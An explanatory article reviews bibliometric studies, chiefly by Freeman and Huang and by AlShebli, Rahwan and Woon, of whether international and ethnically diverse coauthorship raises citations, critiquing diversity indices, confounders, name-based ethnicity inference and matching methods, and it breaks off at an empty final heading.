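# International and ethnically diverse coauthorship and its measured effect on research impact

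## What diversity, coauthorship and research impact mean in these studies

Most scientific papers now have several authors, who often work in different countries or come from different ethnic backgrounds. Bibliometricians, who study scientific publications statistically, have asked for decades whether such papers have more impact than others. They usually measure impact by citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one. Papers with international coauthorship, meaning that the authors' institutions are in at least two countries, receive more citations on average than papers from one country. Kousha and Thelwall (2024) reviewed the research in *Factors associating with or predicting more cited or higher quality journal articles* and found this gap in most settings studied, but a study of the social sciences in the 2000s and a study of Harvard's publications found none. A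 smaller body of work reports a similar gap for ethnic diversity, the mix of ethnic origins among a paper's authors. The citation premium is the percentage by which one group of papers exceeds a comparison group in citations.

Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa note in *Disentangling the collaboration premium* (2026) that governments and universities promote foreign partnerships partly to raise their scientific standing. In *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration*, AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon (2018) advised recruiters always to encourage ethnic diversity, and the same reasoning could support spreading AI safety research over more countries. This reasoning assumes that a team's make-up causes its extra citations and that those citations reflect better research. If the first assumption is wrong, a funder who pays for mixed teams gets nothing for the money. If only the second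 is wrong, the funder gets more attention for the same research, which may still be worth something but is not what most of these programmes promise.

### Workplace, origin and ways of thinking

A citation database records where authors work, but not their ancestry, their upbringing or how they reason. People discussing diversity in science easily confuse these characteristics.

A paper can be international without being ethnically diverse, or the reverse. A joint paper by two researchers with Chinese names, one in Beijing and one in London, is international, but a program that infers ethnicity from names will find no ethnic diversity in it. A paper by a Nigerian, an Indian and a German who share a laboratory in Boston is ethnically diverse but not international. Mejia and colleagues count a paper as international whenever its affiliations span two countries, so even a single author with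 posts in both is enough.

Cognitive diversity, meaning differences in what people know and how they approach a problem, is harder to measure. The argument that mixed teams have better ideas depends on it, but almost no study of citations measures it. Researchers who study organisations sometimes use visible attributes such as ethnicity as stand-ins for values and thinking styles, on the grounds that schooling, religion and local culture shape both. These stand-ins are rough. Mejia and colleagues point out that a third-generation Chinese American and a recent immigrant from China get the same label. Two people of different ancestry who trained under the same supervisor may also think very much alike. Readers can therefore accept a study's link between ethnic diversity and citations without assuming that diverse thinking explains it.

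### Scoring the mix of a team

The studies usually record international coauthorship as yes or no. They measure ethnic diversity with three different scores, all computed from the share *p* of a paper's authors who belong to each origin group.

The Homophily Index is the sum of the squared shares of each origin among a paper's authors, Σ*p*². If a paper has four authors, two of one origin and one each of two others, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the index is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. This is the chance that two authors drawn at random, with the same person allowed to be drawn twice, have the same origin, so a high value means a uniform team.

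Gini impurity, which AlShebli and colleagues use, is one minus that sum, or 0.625 for the same paper. It shares only its name with the Gini coefficient of income inequality.

Mejia and colleagues use Shannon entropy, −Σ*p* ln *p*. For the four-author paper, it is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.347, or about 1.04. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of groups, so it can exceed 1.

| Origins among four authors | Homophily Index | Gini impurity | Shannon entropy |
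|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 3-1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 2-2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 2-1-1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.04 |
| 1-1-1-1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.39 |

The measures rank these five teams in the same order, but they can rank larger teams differently because entropy gives more weight to small minorities. A team of ten authors split 5-5 is more diverse than one split 7-1-1-1 by Gini impurity (0.50 versus 0.48), but less diverse by entropy (0.69 versus 0.94).

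All three scores also depend on the number of authors. Two authors can have a Gini impurity of at most 0.5, while ten authors from ten origins have one of 0.9. Unless researchers account for team size, comparing high-diversity papers with low-diversity papers partly means comparing large teams with small ones.

The name "Homophily Index" can also mislead, because the index only describes who is on the paper. Homophily is the tendency to work with people like oneself more often than chance would produce. In a field where 90% of researchers share one origin, about 66% of four-author teams would consist entirely of that group even if everyone chose coauthors at random. To detect homophily, researchers have to compare real teams with those expected by chance.

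Researchers can also apply the scores to individual scientists, subfields and countries. AlShebli and colleagues distinguish group diversity, measured among one paper's authors, from individual diversity, measured among everyone a scientist has published with. They also average the scores over subfields, and other researchers average them over countries. A pattern across subfields may not hold within them. For example, a subfield might have both diverse teams and high citation counts because it is young and fashionable, even if its papers by diverse teams are cited no more than its other papers.

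### What a citation count records

Raw citation counts are hard to compare, because biologists cite more than mathematicians and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Field normalization adjusts for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A mathematics paper with 6 citations scores 2.0 if the average is 3, while a biology paper with 30 citations scores only 1.0 if the average is also 30.

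Citation averages are unstable because a few papers collect hundreds of citations and most collect a handful. Many studies therefore count top 10% papers, those among the most cited tenth of their field and year. If 8% of single-country papers and 12% of international ones are in this group, international papers are 1.5 times as likely to be in it. Other studies average the logarithms of citation counts, which reduces the influence of the most cited papers. The choice of measure can reverse a result. Kousha and Thelwall report that in comparisons of male and female authors, plain averages favour men and averages of logarithms favour women.

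The studies also count citations over different periods. AlShebli and colleagues count the first five years after publication. Mejia and colleagues counted citations in June 2025 for papers from 2021 to 2025, so some of those papers had been out for only months. Short windows disadvantage risky and unusual research, which may be the kind that diverse teams are supposed to produce.

Even carefully normalized citation counts are not quality scores, because authors cite papers not only to build on them but also to dispute them, to acknowledge a method, or because everyone else in the field does. Mejia and colleagues treat citations as a measure of attention rather than intellectual quality. Kousha and Thelwall find citation data more useful for estimating quality in medicine, health and the physical sciences than in engineering, the social sciences, the arts and the humanities. Measures of novelty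 and expert judgements are more closely tied to a paper's content. Novelty is how unusual a paper's combination of earlier knowledge is, and researchers usually compute it from the reference list. Expert judgements are scarcer, but the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment in which expert panels score research outputs for quality, provides them in large numbers.

### Other causes of the same gap

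Some factors that raise citations also make a team more likely to be international or ethnically mixed. These are called confounders, and even one can make collaboration appear to raise citations when it doesn't. In an invented example, 200 teams publish one paper each, and half of the teams are well funded. The well-funded teams' papers get 20 citations each and the others get 10, because of the funding. Funding also pays for travel and foreign partners, so well-funded teams are more often international. International papers therefore average more citations, even though collaboration has no effect on citations in this example.

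| | International papers | Domestic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded teams | 60, averaging 20 citations | 40, averaging 20 citations |
| Poorly funded teams | 20, averaging 10 citations | 80, averaging 10 citations |
| All teams | 80, averaging 17.5 citations | 120, averaging 13.3 citations |

International papers come out 31% ahead. A funder who saw only the bottom row would conclude that foreign partners pay off.

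The usual remedy is matching, which compares diverse and non-diverse papers that are alike on listed characteristics. Regression, the other common tool, estimates the link between diversity and citations with those characteristics held constant. Matching on funding here would compare 20 with 20 and 10 with 10, and the premium would disappear. But matching is only as good as the data. If the database put a random quarter of each group's teams in the wrong funding category, international papers would still lead by 19% among teams recorded as well funded and by 31% among those recorded as poorly funded. Real studies have a similar problem whenever they use a university's rank in place of its resources.

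Team size is another possible confounder besides money, and probably the most obvious one. Papers with more authors get more citations in nearly every field, and a team of eight is more likely than a team of two to include someone from abroad. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* warns that estimates without controls such as author count can be inflated or wrong. According to Kousha and Thelwall, most research on international coauthorship accounts for team size, but there is no agreed formula for how citations grow with it. A control that assumes a linear relationship can fail to remove all of the team-size effect.

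Similarly, scientists with a strong reputation attract both citations and invitations from foreign colleagues, so their partners may be a result of their success. Institutional prestige also matters, since famous universities draw students and staff from all over the world. So does national wealth, because richer countries publish more highly cited work, and researchers in poor countries often have foreign partners in richer ones.

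Topic is harder to control for, because field normalization uses broad categories. Within astronomy, a result from a shared international observatory may attract far more interest than a catalogue that two colleagues compiled at home, and the observatory paper will have authors from many countries regardless of how well they work as a team. Self-citation can also favor papers with more authors. If each author later cites the paper once in separate work, a paper with eight authors gains six more citations than a paper with two.

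The audience effect consists of the extra citations a paper gets because more people know its authors or come across it, whatever its quality. A coauthor in Brazil, for example, presents the work at Brazilian seminars, and Brazilian researchers then cite it. Unlike the others, this effect is caused by collaboration, so even perfect controls would not remove the premium. The funder's reasoning fails at its second step instead.

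Researchers must decide whether to control for the journal, since papers in highly cited journals receive more citations. If mixed teams write better papers, and better papers get into better journals, controlling for the journal removes part of the effect being measured. Without that control, however, any advantage that famous authors have with editors counts as a benefit of diversity. Neither choice is neutral, so two competent studies of the same papers can report different citation premiums for diverse teams.

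A natural experiment avoids some of these difficulties. It is an outside event, such as a change in visa rules, that affects who works together for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. Such events are rare, which is one reason Kousha and Thelwall found hardly any evidence of cause and effect in the literature they reviewed.

### Reading origin from a name

Since databases do not list ethnicity, nearly all these studies use name-based inference, in which a program assigns each author an ethnic or regional origin from their name. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* describes the alternatives. Surveys let people describe themselves but cannot cover millions of authors, and personnel or immigration records seldom link to publications.

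Most such programs use a simple method, which Lockhart, King and Munsch describe in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (2023). They start from a reference list of people whose group is on record, calculate the share of people with each name who belong to each group, and apply those shares to new people with that name. Many then keep only the most likely group. In US census data, 94% of people named Rodriguez are Hispanic, so that label will usually be right. But about 44% of people named Lee are Asian, 37% White, 17% Black and 2% Hispanic. A program that picks the most likely group labels every Lee as Asian, so a paper by two Lees gets a diversity score of zero. If the two were drawn at random from Americans named Lee, there would be about a 64% chance that they belonged to different groups.

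Some researchers assign an author to a racial or ethnic group only when the name indicates that group with a probability above a threshold, often 90%. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, tested this on US authors and found that it undercounts Black authors and tends to overcount White ones. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so relatively few Black authors have a name that passes the threshold. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend dividing each author among all the groups according to the probabilities. This makes totals more accurate but still does not identify any one author's origin.

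Accuracy also varies by country. Sebo (2023), in *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin*, ran NamSor, a commercial program, on the names of 88,699 researchers and took the country where each one worked as the true origin. This was reasonable because he chose countries with few immigrants. The program got the country wrong for 27% of names and the ethnicity wrong for 20%. It identified the country correctly for 91% of researchers in Poland but only 64% of those in India, and it classified many Brazilian, Mexican and Cuban names as Portuguese or Spanish. It would presumably be less accurate for a laboratory in California, because of migration, mixed marriages and third-generation Americans.

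Such errors can make a team look less diverse or more diverse than it is. A program that classifies a Brazilian name as Portuguese will count a team from Brazil and Portugal as uniform, and a scheme with a category as broad as "Western Europe" will do the same to a team from Portugal and Norway. Errors can also make uniform teams look mixed. If a program mislabels each author with a 20% chance, independently and with the wrong labels scattered over many groups, about 36% of truly uniform two-author teams will look mixed. For four authors the figure is 59%, and for eight it is 83%. This false diversity increases with team size, and so do citations, so a comparison that ignores team size can overstate the premium. Among teams of equal size, both kinds of error mostly pull the measured premium towards zero.

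The errors also vary with scholars' family backgrounds. Lockhart and colleagues compared the programs' guesses with what 19,924 social scientists reported about themselves. Black scholars with a parent who held a PhD were more likely to be labeled correctly than Black scholars whose parents had not attended college, while the pattern was reversed among Indian scholars. Parental education may well affect citations too, and if it does, errors in the diversity score correlate with the outcome being studied.

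Names are well suited to one use, which is studying how readers respond to authors. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020) treats the program's output as the background that a reader would expect from the name, which is close to what such a study needs to measure. That expectation is only a distant proxy in a study of how authors think.

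## Freeman and Huang's study of ethnically mixed teams in the United States

The Harvard economists Richard Freeman and Wei Huang conducted one of the early large studies of ethnic diversity and citations. *Collaborating with People Like Me* (2015) examined more than 2.5 million scientific papers that US-based authors published from 1985 to 2008. Teams whose members shared an ethnic origin published in lower-impact journals and received fewer citations than mixed teams. Freeman and Huang circulated several versions of the analysis from 2012 onwards, which differ on how much of this gap comes from the authors' earlier success.

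### One country and nine groups of names

Every address on these papers is in the United States, so the result concerns authors' origins rather than international coauthorship. Using only US addresses also removes some confounders present in international comparisons, because all the teams work in the same rich country with the same national funding agencies.

*Science*, an article from NAFSA, an American association for international education, reported that the strongest papers came from scientists in "geographically different areas working together". Those areas were all inside the United States.

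Freeman and Huang assigned origins using a program by the economist William Kerr that sorts names into nine groups, including English, European, Chinese, Russian and Korean. English and European are separate groups, so Smith and Müller count as a mixed team. Because the Web of Science, the study's database, gave only initials for first names, Freeman and Huang (2012) could match 74% of names to a group in the first draft of *Collaborating With People Like Me*, compared with about 95% when full first names are available.

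Freeman and Huang used first initials to estimate roughly how many Chinese-named authors had immigrated. Z, Y, Q and X are the first initials of 24.2% of Chinese-named authors but only 0.3% of English-named ones. Assuming that Chinese Americans born in the US more often have first names like Richard, they estimated that 79% of the Chinese-named authors in 2008 were born in China. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Ethnic Patterns in Scientific Collaboration* (2014), Chinese names rose from almost 5% of author names in 1985 to more than 14% in 2008. For Chinese-named authors, "ethnicity" in this study therefore mostly means having immigrated, and usually having learned English as a second language. Limiting the study to the US does not separate either from ancestry.

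The main analysis covers about 1.5 million papers with two, three or four authors. It treats each team size separately, so it needs no formula for how citations grow with the number of authors.

### Whether authors choose coauthors like themselves

Before looking at impact, Freeman and Huang tested for homophily by comparing real teams with random draws from the names in the data. The draws accounted for author order because, in most sciences, the first author is a junior researcher who did most of the work and the last author is the senior researcher who runs the laboratory and raised the money. On two-author papers, 16.6% of first authors and 9.15% of second authors had Chinese names, so random pairing would put two Chinese-named authors together on 0.166 × 0.0915 = 1.52% of these papers. English-named authors made up 49.8% of first authors and 60.2% of second authors, so random pairing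 would put two of them together on about 30%.

The actual share of same-origin papers was higher than the random share in all nine groups. NBER reports that it was only modestly higher for English and European names and many times higher for some of the others. Small groups have more room to exceed chance, so these differences do not show that Chinese or Korean scientists keep to themselves more than English-named ones do. Even if every English-named first author had worked with an English-named second author, the share of all-English papers would have been 49.8%, which is 1.66 times the random share. The same ratio for Chinese-named authors could have reached 6. Freeman and Huang could not rule out that all groups had the same preference for their own members.

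Part of the pattern could also come from geography or specialization. San Francisco has many Chinese researchers, so a scientist there is more likely to have a Chinese coauthor by chance. Freeman and Huang recalculated the figures expected by chance to account for authors' locations and fields, and found similar homophily.

This still doesn't show that anyone prefers coauthors of their own origin. Students often join laboratories run by a professor from their home country, and they will write papers with that professor whatever either of them prefers. Even if preference does play a part, the data can't show whose preference it is. Suppose half of all authors belong to group A and half to group B, and only the As care about origin. Because the As pair up with each other, the Bs have mostly Bs left to work with, and both groups seem to prefer their own equally.

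### Lower-impact journals and fewer citations

Freeman and Huang measured each paper's impact in two ways. The first was the journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations to the journal's articles from the preceding two years. The second was the paper's citations up to 2008, which they converted to a percentile among papers from the same year. Between 20% and 30% of papers had no citations.

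Freeman and Huang's regressions related each measure of impact to the Homophily Index, which is higher for more ethnically uniform teams. They controlled for year, US state, the authors' ethnic groups and 180 subfields. With these controls, more uniform teams of two, three and four authors published in journals with lower impact factors and had lower citation percentiles, as did more uniform teams of five to ten.

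In September 2014, Freeman and Huang summarized their work for a general scientific readership in *Nature*. They wrote that papers with four or five authors of several ethnicities had one to two more citations on average than papers whose authors all had the same ethnicity, a difference of 5–10%. These figures imply an average of about 20 citations per paper. The difference matters little to any one researcher's career, but it is not trivial across a country's research.

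The uniform teams in that comparison were probably mostly English-named. If half of all authors have English names and 14% have Chinese names, about 6% of four-author teams would be entirely English-named by chance, and only 0.04% would be entirely Chinese-named. Homophily raises the Chinese figure, but would have to raise it about 160-fold to match the English one.

Freeman and Huang's February 2014 working paper used a version of the Homophily Index that gave higher scores to teams that chance would rarely produce, rather than the plain sum of squared shares. In a population with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, two majority authors scored 0.36, a mixed pair scored 0.33 and two minority authors scored 0.96. This index mostly separates uniform minority teams from all others and hardly distinguishes majority teams from mixed ones, so the regressions in that version and the 5–10% in *Nature*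 are largely about different teams.

### Authors with weaker earlier records

The *Nature* summary lists the number of authors and the size of ethnic groups among the controls, but not the authors' earlier success. This matters because first and last authors with more earlier papers, and with papers in higher-impact journals, were less likely to write with people of their own origin. Freeman and Huang measured journal impact by averaging the impact factors of the journals that had published each author's earlier papers. The link with journal impact was markedly stronger for the last author, who usually puts the team together.

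Freeman and Huang's explanation is that productive researchers know more people. Someone with thirty papers has met possible coauthors at conferences and through earlier projects, while a newcomer often starts with friends and labmates. On this account, a mixed team partly indicates that its senior author is well established, and such authors get more citations whoever their coauthors are.

In the February 2014 version, adding the authors' earlier records to the regressions removed most of the gap. The link between homophily and journal impact factors shrank substantially, and in papers with three or four authors it was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain what was left. The link with citations lost significance at all three team sizes, with some estimates positive and others negative. With this many papers, an effect of any practical size would probably still have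 been visible. NBER accordingly told its readers that weaker earlier records explain most of the effect.

In the later revision, however, Freeman and Huang found that earlier records explain only part of the gap, and that uniform teams still did somewhat worse when those records were equal. The raw difference has the same direction in every version. But the gap that remains when earlier records are equal, which is the one that matters for the causal argument, appears in one version and largely disappears in another. Because both versions use the same database, this remaining gap is weak evidence for a causal effect.

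In the February version, the gap in journal impact factors was largest among papers whose last author had no earlier publications, and it narrowed as the last author's record grew. The gap in citations did not follow such a regular pattern. If the journal result is right, ethnic uniformity hurts teams most when their leader is inexperienced and does little harm to established laboratories.

### What could explain the rest

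A remaining gap could come from poor measurement of the authors' records. When scientists are identified only by surname and initials, several people called J. Kim look like one very productive scientist. Freeman and Huang partly separated such namesakes by treating a J. Kim in physics and a J. Kim in biochemistry as different people, but two physicists called J. Kim would still share a record. These errors weaken the control for earlier success, so some of its effect stays in the estimate for homophily. The problem is probably worst for Korean and Chinese authors, because many of them share a few surnames, and these groups also show a lot of homophily.

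To check this, Freeman and Huang repeated the analysis on life-science papers in PubMed, a medical database for which other researchers had developed a more careful way to distinguish authors who share a name. The citation gap was noticeably smaller there even before they added earlier records, and it shrank further afterwards. Better name matching cannot explain the smaller initial gap, because the index does not depend on distinguishing namesakes. Freeman and Huang attributed it to differences between the life sciences and other fields.

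The regressions also lack direct measures of funding and institutional prestige, two likely confounders. A control for the state does not distinguish Harvard from a small college elsewhere in Massachusetts.

Controlling for scientists' past records could also make the benefit of diversity look too small. A scientist may have a strong record because she worked with diverse colleagues earlier in her career, and holding that record constant then removes some of the benefit along with the confounding. The study compares papers and does not follow careers, so it cannot show how often this happens.

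If mixed teams do better work, diversity may not be the cause. Freeman and Huang point out that people who choose coauthors for their similarity may pass over someone with more useful skills. In that case uniform teams do worse because their members chose badly, and replacing one member with an equally skilled person of another origin would make no difference. Advocates of diversity usually point to cognitive diversity instead. A shared language and easier communication should help uniform teams, which would work against both effects.

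Freeman and Huang favour the explanation that a wider range of knowledge makes better papers, and they support it with two other findings. Papers with authors at more US addresses appeared in higher-impact journals and received more citations, and so did papers with longer reference lists. Controlling for the authors' earlier records weakened both links, but they remained substantial, unlike the link with homophily. In three-author and four-author papers, teams with more addresses were also more ethnically mixed.

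Other explanations fit the results for addresses and references about as well. A second laboratory may bring new ideas, but it also brings equipment and another group of colleagues who will hear about the paper. A long reference list may reflect wide reading, or the paper may be a review, and reviews attract citations because they are convenient to cite. Authors also sometimes add references to please an editor or a likely referee, as Freeman and Huang acknowledge. A longer list is not necessarily more diverse either, since its references may all be to one narrow specialty.

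An audience effect among later readers cannot explain why mixed teams publish in higher-impact journals, because journals accept papers before most readers can cite them. But editors and referees can favour authors they know, and Freeman and Huang could not separate a last author's connections from the quality of the paper. They suggested analysing the texts of papers to see whether mixed teams' work is more novel.

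The explanations lead to different advice. IZA's *Ethnically diverse co-authors produce better research papers*, a press summary from a German institute for labour economics, suggested that researchers look for coauthors of another ethnicity to improve their chances at a top journal. That would work only if the mix itself raised a paper's quality or its appeal to editors. Freeman made a more modest recommendation, reported in The Scientist's *Diversity Strengthens Publications*, that early-career researchers meet more people by presenting papers at meetings. This could help even if ethnicity has no effect of its own, because a researcher who knows more people can choose coauthors for their skills.

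## AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon's comparison of five kinds of diversity

AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon compared how coauthors' diversity in ethnicity, gender, academic age, discipline and affiliation related to citations. Ethnic diversity had the strongest link. Papers by the most ethnically diverse teams received 10.63% more citations than similar papers by ethnically uniform teams.

The preprint, *Ethnic Diversity Increases Scientific Impact* (2018), put the figure at 11.64%. Physics World covered it under an equally causal headline, *Ethnic diversity boosts scientific impact* (2018). The published version has a more cautious title and slightly smaller numbers but still argues for a causal effect.

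### The papers and the five scores

The data came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications and the citations between them. AlShebli and colleagues randomly picked three subfields from each of eight broad fields, 24 in all, including cardiology, nanotechnology and drama. From five leading journals in each subfield, they took the papers published between 1958 and 2009, leaving out reviews and papers with one author. They then counted the citations each of the 1,045,401 papers received in its first five years. Because the study includes only papers published in leading journals, it does not measure any help diversity gives a team in getting published there.

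AlShebli and colleagues kept a paper only if most of its authors' affiliations were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. They explain in the supplement that these countries share a language and have universities where mixed teams can easily form. International papers can still qualify, so a paper by three authors in Boston and one in Munich stays in the data.

| Kind of diversity | How the study determined it | Papers scored |
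|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Program that sorts full names into 13 groups | 1,045,401 |
| Academic age | Years since first paper, in ten-year bands | 1,045,401 |
| Discipline | Keywords of the author's papers, 19 disciplines | 568,269 |
| Gender | Program that reads first names | 460,238 |
| Affiliation | Institution named on the paper | 207,899 |

Eight of the 13 ethnic groups are European, including British, Nordic and Italian, but one group covers all African names that the program does not class as Muslim. A Briton, a Swede and an Italian therefore get the highest ethnic diversity score possible for three authors, while a team from Ghana and Zambia may get zero. The program assigns about 80% of names correctly.

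None of the five scores measures international coauthorship. The affiliation score comes closest, but it treats two universities in Boston the same as one in Boston and one in Munich. The discipline score excludes every paper with an author whose work has no clear main discipline, even though those authors are the most relevant to a study of mixing disciplines.

### A correlation among 24 averages

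For each subfield, AlShebli and colleagues averaged the ethnic diversity of its papers and the citations they received. Across the 24 subfields, the two averages had a correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. No other kind of diversity correlated as strongly with citations. They concluded that average ethnic diversity alone largely predicts impact. This is a fair description of subfields, but it is weak evidence about any single team.

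Suppose that mixed teams write 80% of nanotechnology papers and 20% of drama papers, and that every nanotechnology paper gets 30 citations and every drama paper gets 5, regardless of who wrote it. The subfield with more mixed teams then has six times as many citations per paper, but no team could gain citations by changing its members.

Real subfields differ in this way because some have more researchers and longer reference lists than others. AlShebli and colleagues found that adjusting citations for publication year made little difference, but they did not adjust for subfield. Full field normalization would have made every subfield average exactly 1, leaving no differences to correlate. Team size also contributes to the correlation, which fell to between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the number of authors, when they compared only papers with equally large teams.

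The supplement also gives the correlation between diversity and citations among individual papers within each subfield. It ranges from 0.00 in drama to 0.20 in history and educational administration, with a median of 0.05. At the median, diversity accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in citations, which is too little to predict a paper's success from its authors' names. Diverse teams could still have a useful citation premium on average, because citations vary so much from paper to paper. If half of the papers in a subfield came from diverse teams and the standard deviation of citations were 1.5 times the mean, a correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a 15% difference in mean citations between the two halves.

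Results for subfields and for individual papers can even differ in direction. *Multidimensional Diversity and Research Impact in Political Science* found that subfields with a higher proportion of minority researchers had fewer citations on average. Minority authors' papers also had fewer citations, but working with colleagues from other groups could close that gap. Someone who saw only the subfield averages might conclude that bringing in minority researchers lowers a paper's impact. That study measured the share of minority researchers rather than the mix within teams, but drawing conclusions about papers from subfield averages would be a mistake with either measure.

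AlShebli and colleagues also ran regressions on individual papers in each of the eight broad fields, holding constant the publication year, number of authors, university ranking and authors' earlier citations. Only ethnic diversity had a positive and statistically significant link to citations in all eight. A rise in the diversity score from 0 to 1 corresponded to between 3.0 and 8.0 extra citations, depending on the field. A team split evenly between two origins scores 0.5 higher than a uniform team, which corresponds to between 1.5 and 4 extra citations.

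These regressions do not clearly support the "preeminence" of ethnic diversity claimed in the paper's title. In seven of the eight fields, the estimate for academic age was larger than the estimate for ethnicity from the same papers. In the social sciences, the estimates were 23.2 for academic age and 4.4 for ethnicity. The exception was engineering and computer science, where the estimate for academic age was close to zero. Ethnicity therefore ranks first for consistency and for the correlation across subfields, but usually not for the size of the estimate.

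### Shuffling the ethnic labels

To separate ethnicity from other factors, AlShebli and colleagues grouped papers by subfield, publication year and number of authors, then randomly shuffled the authors' ethnic labels within each group. They repeated this 1,000 times. Each paper kept its citations, and its authors kept their institutions, gender and academic age.

This gave them a test for homophily like Freeman and Huang's. Real teams were more uniform in ethnicity than shuffled ones, and the difference grew over time because the population of scientists diversified faster than teams did. Shuffling the other labels showed that teams were also more uniform in gender and affiliation than expected by chance, but more mixed in academic age, probably because professors publish with their students.

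They then divided the papers at the median ethnic diversity score. In the real data, the more diverse papers had more citations whatever the publication year or number of authors, but this gap almost disappeared in the shuffled data. AlShebli and colleagues reasoned that only ethnicity had changed, so ethnic diversity could explain the gap in the real data.

The shuffling test does not show that ethnic diversity itself produced the citation gap. Shuffling removes any connection between a label and the person who carries it, so it breaks the link between ethnic diversity and citations, but also the links between ethnic diversity and funding, foreign partners, immigration history and anything else that goes along with it. The gap would vanish whichever of these had produced it.

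The invented example of 200 teams from the first section illustrates this. Suppose its 80 international papers came from ethnically mixed teams instead, and only funding affected citations. Of the 80 mixed teams, 60 had good funding and 20 did not, so mixed teams averaged 17.5 citations and uniform teams 13.3. Randomly reassigning the 80 "mixed" labels would put about 40 on well-funded teams and 40 on poorly funded ones, so both groups would average about 15 citations. The gap would disappear, as it did in the study, even though diversity had no effect on citations.

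The shuffle counts against a few explanations. AlShebli and colleagues shuffled labels only among papers with the same subfield, year and number of authors, so a gap caused entirely by those three characteristics should have remained. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since random labels produced almost no gap. The researchers needed a different method to account for the authors' earlier success or their universities' prestige.

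### Coarsened exact matching

Their third analysis used coarsened exact matching, which works in five steps:

1. Choose a treatment group, here papers with high ethnic diversity, and a control group with low diversity.
2. Divide each possible confounder into broad bins, such as universities ranked 1–100 and 101–200. This is the coarsening.
3. Sort the papers into cells, so that all papers in a cell fall into the same bin on every confounder.
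4. Discard any cell that does not contain papers from both groups.
5. Weight the remaining control papers so that they are spread over the cells in the same proportions as the treatment papers, then compare average citations.

The weight of a control paper is the number of treatment papers in its cell divided by the number of control papers there, multiplied by the ratio of all matched control papers to all matched treatment papers. In this invented example with two cells, both groups have 40 papers, so the last ratio is 1:

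| | Diverse teams | Uniform teams | Weight of each uniform paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading universities | 30 papers, averaging 22 citations | 10 papers, averaging 20 citations | 3 |
| Other universities | 10 papers, averaging 11 citations | 30 papers, averaging 10 citations | 1/3 |

Without weights, diverse teams average 19.25 citations and uniform teams 12.5, a difference of 54%. Most of this difference is because the diverse teams are mainly at leading universities. Weighting raises the uniform teams' average to 17.5 and reduces the difference to 10%, which is the true gap within each cell.

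AlShebli and colleagues matched papers on five factors. These were the year of publication, the exact number of authors, the broad field, the authors' citations per year before the paper, and the ranking of their universities. Only 190,758 papers, about 18% of the total, had all the necessary information. They then compared groups further and further apart in diversity:

| Groups compared, by ethnic diversity | Extra citations for papers | Extra citations for scientists |
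|---|---|---|
| Top 10% and bottom 10% | 10.63% | 47.67% |
| Top 20% and bottom 20% | 10.22% | 43.54% |
| Top 30% and bottom 30% | 4.93% | 28.75% |
| Top 40% and bottom 40% | 5.14% | 23.86% |
| Above and below the median | 3.37% | 15.77% |

The last row is the most relevant to an ordinary team. For a paper that would otherwise receive 30 citations, a 3.37% increase is one more citation. Yet *Diversity of Expertise is Key to Scientific Impact* (2023), a later study of computer science, repeats only the 10.63% figure.

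The "bottom 10%" in the first row also contains about 24% of the papers, because every paper whose authors had a single inferred origin scored exactly zero and went into that group. The 10.63% figure therefore compares very mixed teams with completely uniform ones. After matching, it is based on 13,530 diverse papers and 16,008 uniform ones, a small part of the nine million publications mentioned in the press coverage.

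AlShebli and colleagues reasoned that if diversity raised impact, the difference in citations would grow with the difference in diversity, and it mostly did. But a confounder they didn't match on could produce the same pattern. For example, if mixed teams have foreign partners more often, the most mixed teams probably have them most often.

### What the matching left out

The most important variable missing from the matching is whether the paper was international. In the example of three authors in Boston and one in Munich, the Munich author probably has a German name, which raises the ethnic diversity score, but also works abroad, which may bring citations for other reasons. The matching can pair this paper with one by four British-named colleagues in Boston, and the whole difference in citations then counts as an effect of ethnicity. Separating the two effects requires recording the authors'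 countries as well as their names.

The matching also does not account for funding, and it bins papers by the eight main fields instead of the 24 subfields, so a diverse cardiology paper can share a cell with a uniform nursing paper. Suppose cardiology papers average 30 citations and nursing papers 10. If cardiology makes up 60% of the diverse papers in a cell but 55% of the uniform ones, the diverse papers will lead by almost 5%, even if diversity has no effect. The shuffled data suggest that subfields do not explain most of the overall gap, but that test did not cover the matched comparison between extremes. AlShebli and colleagues report that other bins gave similar results, but they do not say whether they tried the subfields.

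AlShebli and colleagues sorted authors' earlier citations into only three bins, one of which contains the whole top quarter. A few scientists collect far more citations than the rest, so that bin groups them with people who are merely successful. This matters because adding authors' earlier records removed most of the gap in one version of Freeman and Huang's regressions. The university rankings were from 2017, when some of the papers were more than 50 years old. When AlShebli and colleagues ranked each paper by its best university instead of the average of all its universities, the main figure rose slightly to 11.33%.

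Errors in inferring ethnicity from names are less of a concern here, because among teams of exactly the same size they mostly make the measured premium for ethnic diversity smaller than the real one.

*Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* is close to a retest, using 907,024 biomedical papers published from 1991 to 2014. When ethnic diversity was the only predictor in the model, a one-unit rise on the study's diversity scale was associated with about 13% more citations. The full model added controls including funding, the journal, international collaboration, team size and the authors' earlier citations. The association then became slightly negative, at about 2.5% fewer citations, though it was still positive for teams of roughly seven or more authors. The median estimate across 81 versions of the model was also negative.

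This retest does not show that ethnic diversity harms research, because controlling for the journal could hide a benefit. The retest also used biomedical data from different journals and a different measure of diversity, and its results do not show which control mattered most. But if the direction of the estimate depends on the choice of controls, 10.63% is not a reliable measure of the effect of ethnic diversity.

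### Why the figures for scientists are larger

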